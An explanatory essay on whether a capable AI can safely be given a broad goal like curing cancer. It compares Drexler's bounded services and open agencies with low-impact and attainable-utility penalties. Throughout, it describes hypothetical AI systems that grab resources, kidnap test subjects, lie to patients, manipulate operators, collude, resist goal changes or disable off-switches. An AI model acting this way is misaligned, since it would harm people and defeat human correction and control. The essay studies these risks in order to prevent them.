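# Can an AI system safely be asked to cure cancer? Dividing broad goals into bounded tasks

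## Why "cure cancer" is a hard instruction to give safely

Some AI safety research studies how people can give a very capable AI system a large goal and get what they meant. Curing cancer is a common example. Nearly everyone wants it, the work would take years and involve many sciences, and nobody can write down in advance every step it should or should not include. One option is to build a single system that plans the research and carries it out. Another is to split the research into limited jobs, give them to separate AI systems, and have people decide the direction. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) makes the fullest case for splitting the work.

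The cancer example comes from Nate Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Soares imagines asking a superintelligent system, one far better than people at almost all intellectual work, to discover a process that removes cancerous cells from a human body without harming the human. This instruction is already more careful than "cure cancer", since it protects the patient, but it does not rule out stealing resources, spreading robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere, or kidnapping people to use as test subjects.

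This is a thought experiment, and Soares reports no system that did any of these things. How convincing it is depends on an argument about why a capable system might choose such plans unasked.

### What the instruction leaves out

A long list of variables, x₁ to xₙ, can describe the state of the world. The score in Soares's instruction depends on only a few of them, x₁ to xₖ, which cover how many cancerous cells remain and how the patient is doing. The other variables, which include the area of forest still standing, other people's bank balances, and whether the test subjects agreed to take part, don't affect the score. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that a system optimizing such a score "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

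Suppose that one more robotic laboratory raises the chance of a cure by one in a million and requires clearing a square kilometre of forest. The system's goal gives forest no value, so the system would build that laboratory and keep building more until the land runs out or another laboratory stops helping. Soares compares this to linear programming, a branch of mathematics in which the best solution lies at a corner of the permitted region. The conditions of ordinary life are somewhere in the middle of that region. Russell's "often" is important here, because a variable that doesn't affect the cure can stay where it is. The system endangers the things it can trade for a better score, and there are a great many of these when the goal is as demanding as curing cancer.

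This can happen even if the system understands its operators. Soares points out that people know natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, yet do not conclude that contraception is abhorrent. Similarly, a system could work out exactly what its operators meant by "cure cancer" and still have no motive to act on it unless someone had built that motive in.

Adding prohibitions does not solve the problem, because each one closes a single route and the system, still maximizing the same thing, moves to the nearest open one. Soares illustrates this with a proposal that Bill Hibbard published in 2001, to build a system that seeks as many positive human emotions as possible, as judged by a program trained on faces, voices and body language. The easiest way to score well is to mass-produce small mechanical dolls that set off the program. If the rules require real humans, the system can drug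 them. If the rules also forbid drugs, it can stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains directly. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw. In the cancer case, a system forbidden to kidnap patients could still, for instance, lie to them about what they were signing.

### Why a better search makes it worse

People want a superintelligent system for cancer research because it could find approaches that no researcher has thought of. Some of these approaches could be harmful, and researchers can't put them on a list of prohibitions in advance. Soares calls this the problem of unforeseen maximums. The best-scoring plan that people can imagine may be excellent, while the best-scoring plan overall is one that nobody imagined.

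In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by repeated variation and selection, to develop an oscillating circuit. The algorithm ran on physical hardware, and the winning design used the tracks of the circuit board as a makeshift radio to amplify signals from nearby machines. If the algorithm had run on an abstract model that included every feature the designers thought relevant, it would have produced an ordinary standalone oscillator. This is good evidence that even a weak search will exploit whatever its designers forgot to exclude, but it is not evidence that a search program will seek money or power, which requires a separate argument.

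Soares suggests that a system built to model its operators' preferences and act on them might be enough for a concrete goal such as "cure cancer and then await instruction". He also lists ways this could go wrong, including that the system might manipulate its operators into wanting something easier to deliver. In a footnote, he mentions another approach, building systems that pursue their objective less aggressively, but leaves it for other work.

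### Convergent instrumental goals

The separate argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will* sets out two theses that he developed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so great ability does not guarantee good aims. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals. John Danaher, writing in 2014 for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, explained that anything that raises an agent's chances of success across many goals and many environments is likely to become a subgoal.

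Bostrom's convergent instrumental goals are self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology, and more resources. All five would help a system cure cancer. It will not find a cure if someone switches it off or redirects it to malaria, and it will work faster if it is more intelligent and has better instruments and more money, computers and laboratories. On this account, the theft in Soares's example requires no malice or malfunction, because resources help and the instruction put no limit on how to get them.

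A goal can be unsafe even if its subject is narrow. Drexler recalls a conversation around 1990 in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky observed that turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery could serve the goal of playing the best possible game of chess, since there is no point at which more effort stops helping.

Researchers dispute how far the thesis reaches. J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to examine what an ideally rational agent would tend to do if its desires were picked at random. Gallow found a bias towards preserving those desires, as Bostrom had conjectured, and a bias towards choices that leave less to chance. This formally supports one item on Bostrom's list, but an agent that preserves its desires won't necessarily steal laboratory equipment.

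Drexler objects to the thesis's scope. He reads Bostrom's argument as covering agents whose goals concern the future and have no set limit in extent or duration. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, so gathering extra resources would be wasted effort. The argument does apply to "cure cancer", which has an end point but no deadline, budget or list of permitted means. Drexler accepts Bostrom's warning for cases like this one, and calls it persuasively argued that self-improving, general-purpose agents cannot safely be given broad goals. He and Soares largely agree that the plain instruction is dangerous, but differ over whether anyone needs to give it.

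### Agents, planners and services

A system that only proposes plans can still be dangerous, because people may carry out a harmful one. Taylor and colleagues (2016) describe a team that asks a machine-learning system only for plans to find a cure for Parkinson's disease. One plan is to rent computers to search through possible remedies. Another is to build more and more robotic laboratories, which would experiment quickly but do great damage to the biosphere. The team needs some way to get plans like the first, or at least to recognize the second as harmful before carrying it out.

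The debate therefore needs separate words for systems that plan, systems that act, and the work that people give them.

| Term | Meaning | Example from cancer research |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A system best described as pursuing goals by planning and acting in the world | A system that receives the goal of curing cancer, hires laboratories, orders reagents and changes course as results arrive |
| Planning system | An AI system that works out how to reach a goal, whether or not it also carries out the plan | A system that drafts a ten-year programme of trials for a funder to read |
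| Bounded task | A task with set limits on purpose, time, resources, scope of action and permitted side effects | Rank 10,000 compounds by how well they should bind to one protein, by Friday, on one computer cluster, without ordering anything or contacting anyone |
| AI service | An AI system that delivers a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time | A system that receives a scan and returns the outline of the tumour within a minute |
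| Task decomposition | Splitting a broad goal into smaller tasks with results that fit together | Dividing the search for a drug into choosing a target protein, screening compounds, testing for toxicity and designing a trial |

Agents and services overlap. A robot that runs one approved experiment overnight and then stops is an agent that delivers a service, and Drexler expects plenty of such agents. He defines a service as something that performs a task for a client, which may be a person or another program. Under this definition, an autonomous system working towards its own ends would not be a service, even if its results were useful.

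### Knowledge, task and freedom to act

For the cancer question, it helps to separate three things that people often treat as one when they call an AI "powerful": how much it knows, how broad its task is, and how freely it may act.

Drexler uses translation as an example. A perfect translator would need to know chemistry, history, sport, and a good deal about human motives, because texts cover all of these. Yet it would only take in text and output text, with no freedom to do anything else. Google's 2016 translation system, trained on tens of millions of sentence pairs, already worked this way on a modest scale. More knowledge would improve its translations without widening its task.

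Knowledge, breadth of task and freedom to act can also vary separately in a laboratory. A system could absorb every paper on tumours and do nothing except estimate whether a given compound is toxic. A program that knows much less could do real damage if it reordered supplies from an unlimited purchasing account. A planning system that drafts a ten-year research programme has a very broad task but no power to carry any of it out, though the people who read the draft do have that power. Soares's imagined system is at the maximum on all three. It knows more than any researcher, its task is the whole problem, and nothing restricts what it may do.

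If the three can vary independently, people could have superhuman knowledge of cancer without an unrestricted system pursuing a cure. Translation shows that this is possible for at least one task. But translation is unusually easy to bound, because each sentence is soon finished and the system never has to decide what to work on next. Drexler leaves open how many other tasks are like it.

### The services view as forecast and as advice

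Drexler developed his alternative in documents he shared online between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, collected them into a technical report in 2019. Because of this origin, the report has forty loosely connected sections, which Drexler organized for readers to skim. He calls the model Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). In this model, general ability comes from a large and growing collection of AI services, including services that build new services, and no single agent has to have all of it. One section quotes Soares's cancer passage and uses it as the starting point for a case study of biomedical research.

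Writers before Drexler had discussed ways to get answers from AI without letting it act freely. A "tool" AI works out a result and leaves people to use it, while an "oracle" AI only answers questions. The usual objection to oracles was that a superintelligent one might answer deceptively to serve its own aims, and that several set to check one another might collude. Drexler replies that collusion is fragile among many systems with different knowledge and opposing roles, since a single critic could expose a false answer. His proposal is also less restrictive than an oracle, because services may act in the world within the limits of their task. Steering a car, for example, counts as a service.

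Drexler makes two claims that are easy to confuse. He predicts that AI will develop as services, because research and development already consists of separate tasks, which developers automate piece by piece. He also recommends that developers keep to this pattern on purpose, because it avoids the dangers of open-ended agents. He labels the claims "descriptive" and "prescriptive" and calls their agreement fortunate, because people adopt safety measures more readily when the field is already moving that way. He sometimes makes both claims at once, as when he writes that powerful services "will (or readily could)" arrive before powerful agents. The first word is a forecast, but the phrase in parentheses makes the outcome depend on what people choose.

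The forecast and the advice need different evidence. Drexler based the forecast on the AI of 2016 to 2018, such as translation, image recognition and automated search for better neural networks. If developers build general agents anyway, the forecast is wrong, but the advice could still be sound. It would be harder to follow, because developers would have to give up something they wanted. Even if services do come to dominate, somebody could still combine them into the sort of agent Soares described.

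Four questions divide those who would split up the goal of curing cancer from those who would hand it over whole:

1. Can people divide the goal into bounded tasks and still get a cure when they put the results together?
2. Do limits on each task keep AI systems within limits, including when many of them work together?
3. Will people keep the strategic decisions for themselves and control who may use systems that plan?
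4. Will developers who accept costs or delay for the sake of safety stay ahead of those who do not?

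## The case for dividing the goal among bounded services

The work of curing cancer is already divided among many people and institutions. Chemists design molecules, hospitals recruit patients, charities choose which projects to fund, and regulators decide whether a trial may begin. Drexler bases his case study of biomedical research on this division of labour, sorting the roles into scientific research, research direction (which includes money, project management and review), clinical practice, and oversight by citizens' groups, regulatory agencies and legislatures. AI systems could take over or assist with many of these jobs separately, and then no system would receive the instruction that worried Soares.

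In 2019 Drexler also doubted that developers would treat all of cancer research as a single task for one generic system to learn. Developing even one new diagnostic test takes several distinct skills, from working out the concept to analysing the data.

Drexler does not propose to automate everything on the list, because spending, experiments on living subjects and the treatment of patients all call for strong human oversight. Laws and institutional rules usually require it already. He counts oversight as part of the task, since a trial that skipped its ethics committee would be illegal. AI could improve this oversight, for instance by explaining what a complicated research plan would do to people, or by pointing a busy committee to the pages most likely to concern it.

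### Setting the limits of a task

According to Drexler, engineers normally limit an objective's purpose, scope of action, resources and permitted side effects. The software in a self-driving car, for example, drives one particular car, usually on particular streets. He expects future systems that study cancer biology to be similarly limited, running experiments in particular laboratories while other systems write up the results. Elsewhere he adds a time limit, since a client wants a service finished without undue delay.

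Drexler does not write out these limits for any job in cancer research. The table below illustrates them with an invented example, a drug against one type of lung tumour, and its figures are also invented.

| Task | Purpose | Permitted actions | Resources | Time limit | Output | Who approves the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Find proteins that the tumour needs in order to grow | Read papers and one licensed set of tumour data; run statistics | 5,000 processor-hours on one cluster | 14 days | Twenty proteins, with the evidence for and against each | A panel of cancer biologists |
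| Proposing molecules | Design compounds that should bind to one approved protein | Simulate compounds; order nothing and contact nobody | 20,000 processor-hours on one cluster | 30 days | 200 structures with predicted toxicity | The project's head chemist |
| Running laboratory experiments | Measure how the 200 compounds affect tumour cells and healthy cells | Run approved protocols on the robots of one laboratory; buy nothing | One laboratory and the cells and reagents supplied | 30 days | All measurements, including failed runs | The laboratory's director and safety committee |
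| Designing trials | Draft a first trial of one compound in patients | Read the results and records of past trials; contact no patients or doctors | 1,000 processor-hours | 10 days | A protocol with doses, rules for stopping and a consent form | An ethics committee and the medicines regulator |
| Allocating funds | Compare proposals for a budget of $20 million | Read and score proposals; no access to payments | 500 processor-hours | 7 days | Three possible budgets with expected costs, benefits and risks | The funder's board |
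| Reviewing | Find errors and hidden harms in one plan or result | Read the plan and its data; rerun the analysis; change nothing | 500 processor-hours | 3 days | A written list of objections | The committee or board that must decide on the plan |

Each of Soares's examples of harm now requires a permission that the relevant service lacks. The service that runs experiments cannot build more laboratories, because it may not buy anything. The service that designs trials never deals with patients, so hospitals still recruit them, under the consent rules that the ethics committee has approved. Side effects need limits as well. The experiments will use up cells and produce chemical waste, and somebody has to decide how much waste is acceptable and where it goes.

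Writing good limits for thousands of such tasks would take a lot of work, and Drexler would give some of it to AI too. News, history, novels, advice columns and court judgments contain an enormous record of what people think of one another's actions. A system trained on this record could predict which actions people would approve of and which would appal them. Developers could use its predictions to suggest useful functions and to propose restrictions they might otherwise forget. They could find its mistakes by inviting the public to invent cases it gets wrong.

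Such a model would reject a plan to kidnap test subjects, because the kidnapping is part of the plan. It would not reject a new compound for damaging the liver if nobody had predicted the damage. Drexler himself distinguishes predicting whether people would approve of an event from predicting the event. He also thinks approval may be fairly simple to model for self-driving cars but intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs. Ranking proteins is much closer to the self-driving case, while deciding how a country should divide its health budget is closer to the intractable one.

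### Why deadlines matter

The table restricts what each service may do, and Drexler also wants to remove the reason for doing more. Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis implies that even a superintelligent system can have the goal of finishing a small job by Friday. Such a system would waste effort if it gathered resources that become useful only later.

Whether the effort is wasted depends on how long the job lasts. Suppose a screening service has one laboratory. It can start screening immediately, or spend 60 days acquiring a second laboratory, with no screening in the meantime, and then work at double speed. Over a job of T days, the first plan yields T laboratory-days of screening. The second yields 2 × (T − 60), or nothing if the job ends within 60 days.

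| Length of the job | Screen from the first day | Acquire a second laboratory first |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 laboratory-days | 0 laboratory-days |
| 120 days | 120 laboratory-days | 120 laboratory-days |
| 365 days | 365 laboratory-days | 610 laboratory-days |
| 3,650 days | 3,650 laboratory-days | 7,180 laboratory-days |

The two plans break even at 120 days. With a limit of 30 days, a service whose only goal is its own screening has no reason to acquire a second laboratory, even if nobody has forbidden it. With a limit of a year, it does better by expanding first.

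The incentive to acquire laboratories is much stronger over ten years. If every further laboratory also took 60 days to acquire, the best plan would be to spend the first 1,800 days acquiring thirty more and screening nothing. All 31 would then work for the remaining 1,850 days and yield 57,350 laboratory-days, almost sixteen times as much as the original laboratory alone. For nearly five years, the system would look as if its real purpose were to own laboratories.

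The same calculation applies to other resources. If a resource takes a days to get and then multiplies the speed of work by k, getting it first is worthwhile only when T is greater than ka/(k − 1). This threshold is always greater than a, so a deadline shorter than a days removes the motive to get the resource, however much it would speed up the work.

This is reassuring about laboratories, which are slow to build or buy, but much less so about computers. A service that could double its processing power by spending an hour renting machines would break even after two hours. The service in the table that chooses targets has 14 days, so its deadline doesn't discourage renting, and only the cap on processor-hours prevents it. As AI systems get quicker at acquiring resources, designers will have to rely less on deadlines and more on the other limits.

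### Research that takes years

A cancer programme can easily last ten years, which, as argued above, is dangerously long for a single goal. Drexler answers that no service needs to hold the ten-year goal. He applies this to running the services as well as to the research. Consulting users, choosing and configuring systems, supplying them with resources, checking their quality and upgrading them can each have an end date and a budget. Developing a service is a separate task from providing it, and can also be bounded.

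A trial that follows its patients for five years has to take five years, but an AI service does not have to pursue a goal for that long. The hospitals could call on a service once a month to analyse the new results within a day. This would divide the work into sixty short tasks, and a committee could decide after each one whether the trial should continue.

Someone still has to think about the whole ten years. In Drexler's model people do this, and they can ask AI services to propose long-range plans. Such a plan may sensibly include acquiring a second laboratory, but the funder's board weighs the purchase against other uses of the money, and the service that would work in the laboratory has no part in the decision.

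This works only if the service's goal ends when its task does, and a date in the instructions does not guarantee that. If developers train a screening service on 30-day jobs but score it by how many of its compounds become approved drugs eight years later, its goal could come to extend past the thirtieth day. A second laboratory would then be worth having again, because the T in the calculation is the period over which results count for the system. Developers would have to score the quality of the screening itself, which they can measure within the month, even though it is only a rough guide to which compounds will help patients.

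Drexler concedes that Bostrom's five goals reappear at the level of the whole economy. Useful services earn money, which their owners spend on more computers. People tend not to delete software they depend on. Competition improves the technology, and security services protect programs against tampering. He compares these tendencies to tropisms, such as a plant's unplanned growth towards light. Attributing a will to them would be like attributing one to an ecosystem. This is a fair reply to anyone who fears a hidden mastermind, but a weaker one to Soares's point about the biosphere, because an economy can clear a forest without having a will.

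### Making unneeded activity expensive

Soares worries that a more powerful search finds more extreme plans (Section 1). Drexler argues that stronger optimization has the opposite effect for bounded tasks. Engineers who push a design hard towards one purpose remove whatever does not serve it, which is why a racing car cannot carry a load of passengers. Similarly, Drexler writes that AI components "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination" if developers optimize them for economy as well as quality, because time spent on anything other than the task then counts against them.

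Drexler's conditions are that the objective must be bounded in space, time and scope, and that the scoring must penalize both the resources a system uses and unintended effects that matter to people. In Soares's example, the forest doesn't affect the system's score, but under these conditions clearing it would lower the score.

The conditions depend on one another, because charging a system for resources restrains it far better when the value of its task has a ceiling. Suppose, with invented prices, that developers give one system the whole goal of curing cancer, value a cure at $10 trillion and charge the system for everything it uses. A robotic laboratory that raises the chance of a cure by one in a million is then worth $10 million to the system. It will not build the laboratory for $50 million, but it will for $5 million, and it will keep building laboratories as long as the next one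 is worth more than it costs. If the price leaves out the forest cleared for a laboratory, the system will still clear the forest. Now suppose the task is to rank 10,000 compounds, and the best possible ranking is worth $100,000. The system will not build the laboratory at either price, because both are far more than the whole task is worth.

Drexler suggests that developers could set the price of computation above the market rate during development, so that the finished system has little capacity for modelling and planning beyond its task. A perverse plan that works through some unexpected mechanism takes a lot of computation to work out, and a system without spare capacity may never find it. This could prevent dangers that nobody had listed, which Soares's prohibitions could not do. But it assumes that keeping unneeded abilities takes significant computing resources, and language models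 later cast doubt on that assumption.

Designing such a system can also be a bounded task. An AI service that has to produce a good tumour-outlining program by the end of the month, on a fixed set of machines, does not need to act in the outside world. Drexler extends this to services that design other design services, so that progress in AI does not depend on any system with an open-ended goal of improving itself.

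### Learning a task without defining it

Soares pointed out that even the harmless-sounding part of his instruction, to remove the cancer without harming the human, is hard to specify. Drexler accepts that nobody can define human welfare formally, but he argues that biomedical research doesn't have to wait for a definition, again using translation as his example.

Nobody has ever formally defined what it means to translate a sentence well. The example sentences, scoring method and computation limits used for Google's translation system determined its task, and no engineer had to add a rule against doing anything else.

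Google later trained nearly the same design to translate in both directions between twelve pairs of languages. The model had no more adjustable parameters than a model for one pair, and it did almost as well as the best single-pair models. Researchers found that in such multilingual systems, sentences with the same meaning in different languages produced similar internal patterns. Although the systems had learned something like general knowledge of meaning, they still only translated.

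Many jobs in medicine could work in the same way. Radiologists have outlined tumours on many scans, and a system can learn to do this from their outlines without being given a definition of a tumour or of a good life. A system can also learn to predict toxicity from records of past tests. In both cases people can recognize a good answer and check it against a radiologist's outline or a test result.

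Translation is an easy case, though. There are millions of examples to learn from, any bilingual reader can spot a bad sentence, and mistakes seldom hurt anyone. A system that designs trials would have far fewer examples, it might take years to find out whether a design was good, and a bad one could harm patients. Drexler claims only that the property "may generalize quite widely". Among the jobs in the table, it looks strong for proposing molecules, where an experiment can test the answer within weeks, and weaker for designing trials.

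Training a system on past boards' decisions hardly helps with allocating funds. The system would learn what those boards preferred, which would not settle what the current board ought to do when, for example, it may have to choose between a rare childhood cancer and a common cancer of old age. In the table, the service offers three budgets and the board picks one. Drexler's approach avoids the need to define human welfare partly by leaving such questions to people, who answer them case by case and often disagree.

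### Planning as a service

A research programme also needs systems that can plan, and planning is the ability that most alarms people who worry about superintelligence. Drexler acknowledges that a useful design system would model the outside world, form plans and talk to people, the same features that Bostrom considered hazardous in a question-answering system. Drexler expects great demand for such systems anyway, and he tries to show that the work inside them divides into parts, none of which resembles an agent with its own aims for the world.

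He uses engineering design as his example of planning. Suppose a hospital wants an implant that releases a drug next to a tumour. In Drexler's scheme the work would go roughly as follows:

1. One component talks with the doctors and turns their wishes, sketches and references to older devices into an informal concept.
2. Another turns the concept into a technical specification, and goes back to the doctors when something is unclear or contradictory.
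3. A third generates candidate designs, simulates each one, scores it against the specification and tries again.
4. A shared library keeps designs and parts that worked, so that later projects can reuse them.
5. Before anyone builds the implant, people and AI systems screen the best candidates and compare them with rival designs. Experience with the finished device then feeds into later designs.

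Human engineers already organize their work in much the same way. Drexler infers that a single agent would have to perform the same steps internally, so giving it the whole job would not simplify the work. "Hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away," he writes. Real projects would divide further, since the methods for designing a circuit have little in common with those for designing an aircraft wing or a chemical synthesis. No component has the task of improving its own structure or bringing about some preferred state of the world.

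The third step deserves some suspicion because generating candidates and keeping the best scorers is the kind of search that Soares warned about. Such a search produced Bird and Layzell's circuit, which turned into a radio, and a search for implants could exploit a gap in the simulation as easily. Dividing the work does not prevent this, but it lets other systems and people examine the drawing that the search produces before anybody makes the implant. Their chance of catching the fault depends on how well they understand the drawing, and they could miss it in a very clever design.

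Drexler thinks consulting people improves design, because a design that ignores what its users want is a bad one. But oversight can add a lot of time even when it improves the result. In the invented cancer table, the six time limits total 94 days, and if each of the six approvals took two weeks, they would add another 84. Drexler also warns that people may approve of things that harm them, such as foods made to stimulate the appetite regardless of health. Competition could produce design services that likewise please their clients but serve them badly.

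### Open agencies

In 2023, when large language models had become the most general AI systems in use, Drexler proposed a newer form of the idea called the open agency model. "Agency" here means an organization, like a government agency, not a single agent. The model separates the jobs of proposing, criticizing, choosing and executing.

To develop a drug this way, people would first write a prompt, a request that might include a goal, a budget and a rough sketch of the kind of plan they have in mind. Several generative models, which produce text or other material in response to prompts, would each write multiple plans. Other systems would look for weaknesses in the plans and compare them to help people choose one. Task-focused agents would then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a schedule and a budget, while separate monitors reported on the results so that the plan could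 be changed.

Most of the plans would be rejected, and a rejected plan has no effect. Drexler emphasizes this selection because people already use language models this way, asking for several answers and keeping one. Each plan also has to be written in a form that downstream systems can follow, which gives people a chance to read it. He recommends rejecting plans that come with poor explanations.

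The separation changes several standard problems in AI safety. An agent with a fixed goal may resist attempts to change it, but a planning model gets a new goal with each prompt. An open agency also has to write out its plans, which might otherwise stay hidden inside an agent. People can keep redirecting a collection of smaller systems, while they may get only one chance to set the goal of a single dominant agent. Drexler claims that these differences would make imperfect alignment methods more effective and failures less damaging, but he does not claim that they make the components trustworthy.

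The model suits work that brings together many skills over a long time. Drexler's examples include developing a drug and building a factory. The model does not suit every task, and he sees nothing wrong with using one agent to drive a car or play a board game, where decisions come fast and one person would do the job alone.

The 2023 model divides the work by role. "Division of labor does not imply division of competence," Drexler writes, and one very capable model could in principle fill every role. A single language model might write the research plan in one session, criticize it in another and operate the laboratory robots in a third. Safety therefore has to come from what each role allows the system to see and do, and from having different systems check one another, rather than from keeping the system that runs experiments ignorant of how to plan. If copies of one model fill all the roles,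 the critic may well share the planner's blind spots, which is presumably why Drexler asks for critics that are "diverse" and "independent".

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, by the researcher known as davidad, also uses the term, for an early draft of his approach to alignment. In March 2024 he noted that his later programme, Safeguarded AI, had largely replaced the draft, but that he still considered the programme an open agency architecture.

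### What language models changed

In 2023, Drexler conceded that AI had developed differently from what he had pictured in his 2019 report. He had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, but a single technology emerged that could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the report, had made much the same point. It agreed with much of the report but argued that it had neglected foundation models, large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. It said the report gave the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for every task in the economy.

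The concession most weakens the argument from optimization. Drexler wrote in 2019 that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, because developers would remove abilities that cost money and did not help with translation. But it proved cheaper to build one language model with many abilities and use it for everything. A service that summarizes papers on tumours may also be able to write computer programs or draft a fundraising plan. His comparison with the bus and the racing car no longer describes what such systems can do, though limiting their resources can still affect what they do within a task.

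Drexler defended the rest by saying that general ability makes specialized roles easier to fill. Developers can adapt one broad model to a narrow job with extra training or a carefully written prompt, in less time than it would take to build a specialist. This fits his earlier point about translation, that broad knowledge can serve a narrow task. It also means that developers and users now impose the narrow role on a model that could do much else, and another prompt can remove it. Drexler acknowledged that the same models can play an agent that plans to conquer the world if prompted to.

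He later grew more confident about where AI was heading. His *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025) describes systems in which one model directs several specialized agents, and suggests that being a generalist has become a specialized role. In the cancer case, the generalist would be the coordinator, which assigns the tasks and combines the results. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on two years of his essays, goes further and claims that multi-component systems have become dominant, and that most so-called agentic AI organizes work on tasks rather than pursuing goals of its own.

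This is Drexler's own reading of a trend he had predicted, and it supports only part of his case. A system made of fifty components can still have no deadline, no spending limit and permission to buy anything. Somebody has to set the limits in the cancer table, whether the work goes to one model or to fifty. The retrospective lists remaining dangers, including systems that follow the letter of their instructions but not the intent, systems that only appear to be aligned, and people who misuse them. Drexler treats these as engineering and governance problems that do not follow inevitably from high ability.

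In 2019 Drexler argued that a general agent would be harder to build than a set of services and would offer nothing extra, so developers would have little reason to try. In his 2023 review he conceded that, because language models combine so many abilities in one system, general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed, and that developers would probably build them. He still knew of no good argument that such agents would be more useful or safer than an organized set of services, though Richard Ngo, among others, has offered arguments for their usefulness. With the technical obstacle lower than Drexler had thought, his proposal depends more on developers choosing to follow it.

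## The case for limiting what a single system aims at

Developers who prefer one general system to a collection of services can still restrict what that system aims at. Soares's imagined system is dangerous because it pushes a score as high as possible, and the score leaves out most of what people care about. Developers might remove the danger by changing the score or how the system chooses among plans, without dividing cancer research into small jobs.

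### Why a modest target is not enough

The simplest change is to give the system a smaller goal, but this may not limit the resources it uses. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of part of his book, lists this agent among those that could harm people by turning most resources into infrastructure. The agent could do this because it can never be certain that it has made exactly ten.

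Suppose one inspection makes the agent 99.9% certain, and a second camera raises this to 99.99%. Each further camera adds a tenth as much certainty as the one before, but always some, and the goal gives the agent no reason to save resources. A system meant to cure a single patient would have the same reason to keep scanning her, since no scan can rule out one last cancerous cell. Drexler wanted services to have both a deadline and a penalty for using resources, and either would end the checking.

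Another option is a satisficer, a system that accepts any plan scoring above some threshold. If the threshold is a 95% chance of remission, a satisficer can stop once it has a plan that good. But a plan to seize every hospital in the country might also pass, and the threshold gives the system no reason to prefer an ordinary one. Building a second system that maximizes the score would usually pass too, an objection that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) calls obvious. So a safe design needs something that counts against extreme plans.

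### Charging for changes to the world

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, point out that an AI could satisfy the goal "cure this person's cancer" by killing her and destroying every cell in her body. They don't try to list everything the AI should avoid. Instead they give it this utility function:

U = u − μR

Here u measures success at the task, R measures how much the AI changes the world, and μ sets how heavily the change counts. They cap u at a level the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty but leave R uncapped, so an enormous success cannot make up for an enormous change.

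R is hard to define because every action changes something. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world with one in which the AI never came on. They would describe both worlds with millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. In one version, R is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination V of these facts:

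R = max over V of |P(V | on) − P(V | off)|

None of the facts matters much by itself, but the hope is that an AI could not gain great power without affecting some of them. Effects that nobody could predict add little to R, so an AI that happens to swing a very close election by serving a voter apricots for breakfast has not had a high impact in the intended sense.

Choosing μ is also hard. Designers could start with a very high value, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI may go straight from doing "nothing" to doing "something dangerous". The invented figures below show how this could happen.

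| Plan | Success, u | Impact, R, if few people notice the cure | Impact, R, if the cure changes medicine and AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test compounds in one laboratory | 0.6 | 6 | 80 |
| Take over every laboratory | 1 | 100 | 100 |

If few people notice the cure, the AI chooses the single laboratory for any μ between about 0.004 and 0.1, a comfortably wide range. If the cure has wide effects, no value of μ makes it choose the single laboratory. Instead, as designers lower μ past 0.01, the AI switches directly from doing nothing to taking over every laboratory. Armstrong and Levinstein consider such wide effects a real possibility, because even the news that an AI had done something could affect economic policy and the future of AI research.

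A cure for cancer is supposed to have wide effects, so designers who penalize an AI for changing the world would have to exempt the change they want. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an AI that recommends one of a thousand shares. A random choice would pick the best share one time in a thousand, and the designers ask the AI to keep the world close to what it would have been if that had happened. The same method could let an AI choose one of a thousand compounds for a laboratory to test, though it could not recommend a drug that is missing from the list. The AI could recommend the compound that works, but it would be penalized for any change that a lucky guess would not also have caused, such as a takeover of the laboratory.

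Armstrong and Levinstein also describe two AIs that aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. One works out the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical, and each assumes the other is switched off. Each therefore expects the laser to miss and its own impact to be low, but together they save the Earth. This works only if neither AI can find out that the other is on. The example also illustrates a danger they acknowledge, that many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact nobody wanted.

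Comparing the world with one that never had the AI causes a further problem in medicine. A cancer patient would probably have died without the AI, so her recovery, but not her death, would count as a change.

### Keeping other goals within reach

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes a similar problem. A robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that would carry it to destruction. If the robot is also penalized for any difference from a world in which it never acted, it does best by rescuing the vase, collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. Under the paper's method, attainable utility preservation, the robot instead compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once it has rescued the vase, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so putting it back no longer reduces the penalty.

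Their method also measures impact differently. The designers give the agent some extra goals, called auxiliary goals, which it never has to pursue. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do at that goal from then on if it took action a in situation s. The penalty adds up how far the action moves these values from where doing nothing (∅) would leave them:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

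The agent then maximizes its ordinary reward minus λ × Penalty / Scale, where λ sets the strength of the penalty and Scale is usually the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅). Breaking expensive equipment incurs a large penalty because it lowers the agent's ability to reach many goals. The formula counts changes in both directions, so it also penalizes gaining abilities. This is useful because an agent that disables its off-switch gains the ability to pursue nearly every goal, and people could no longer correct it.

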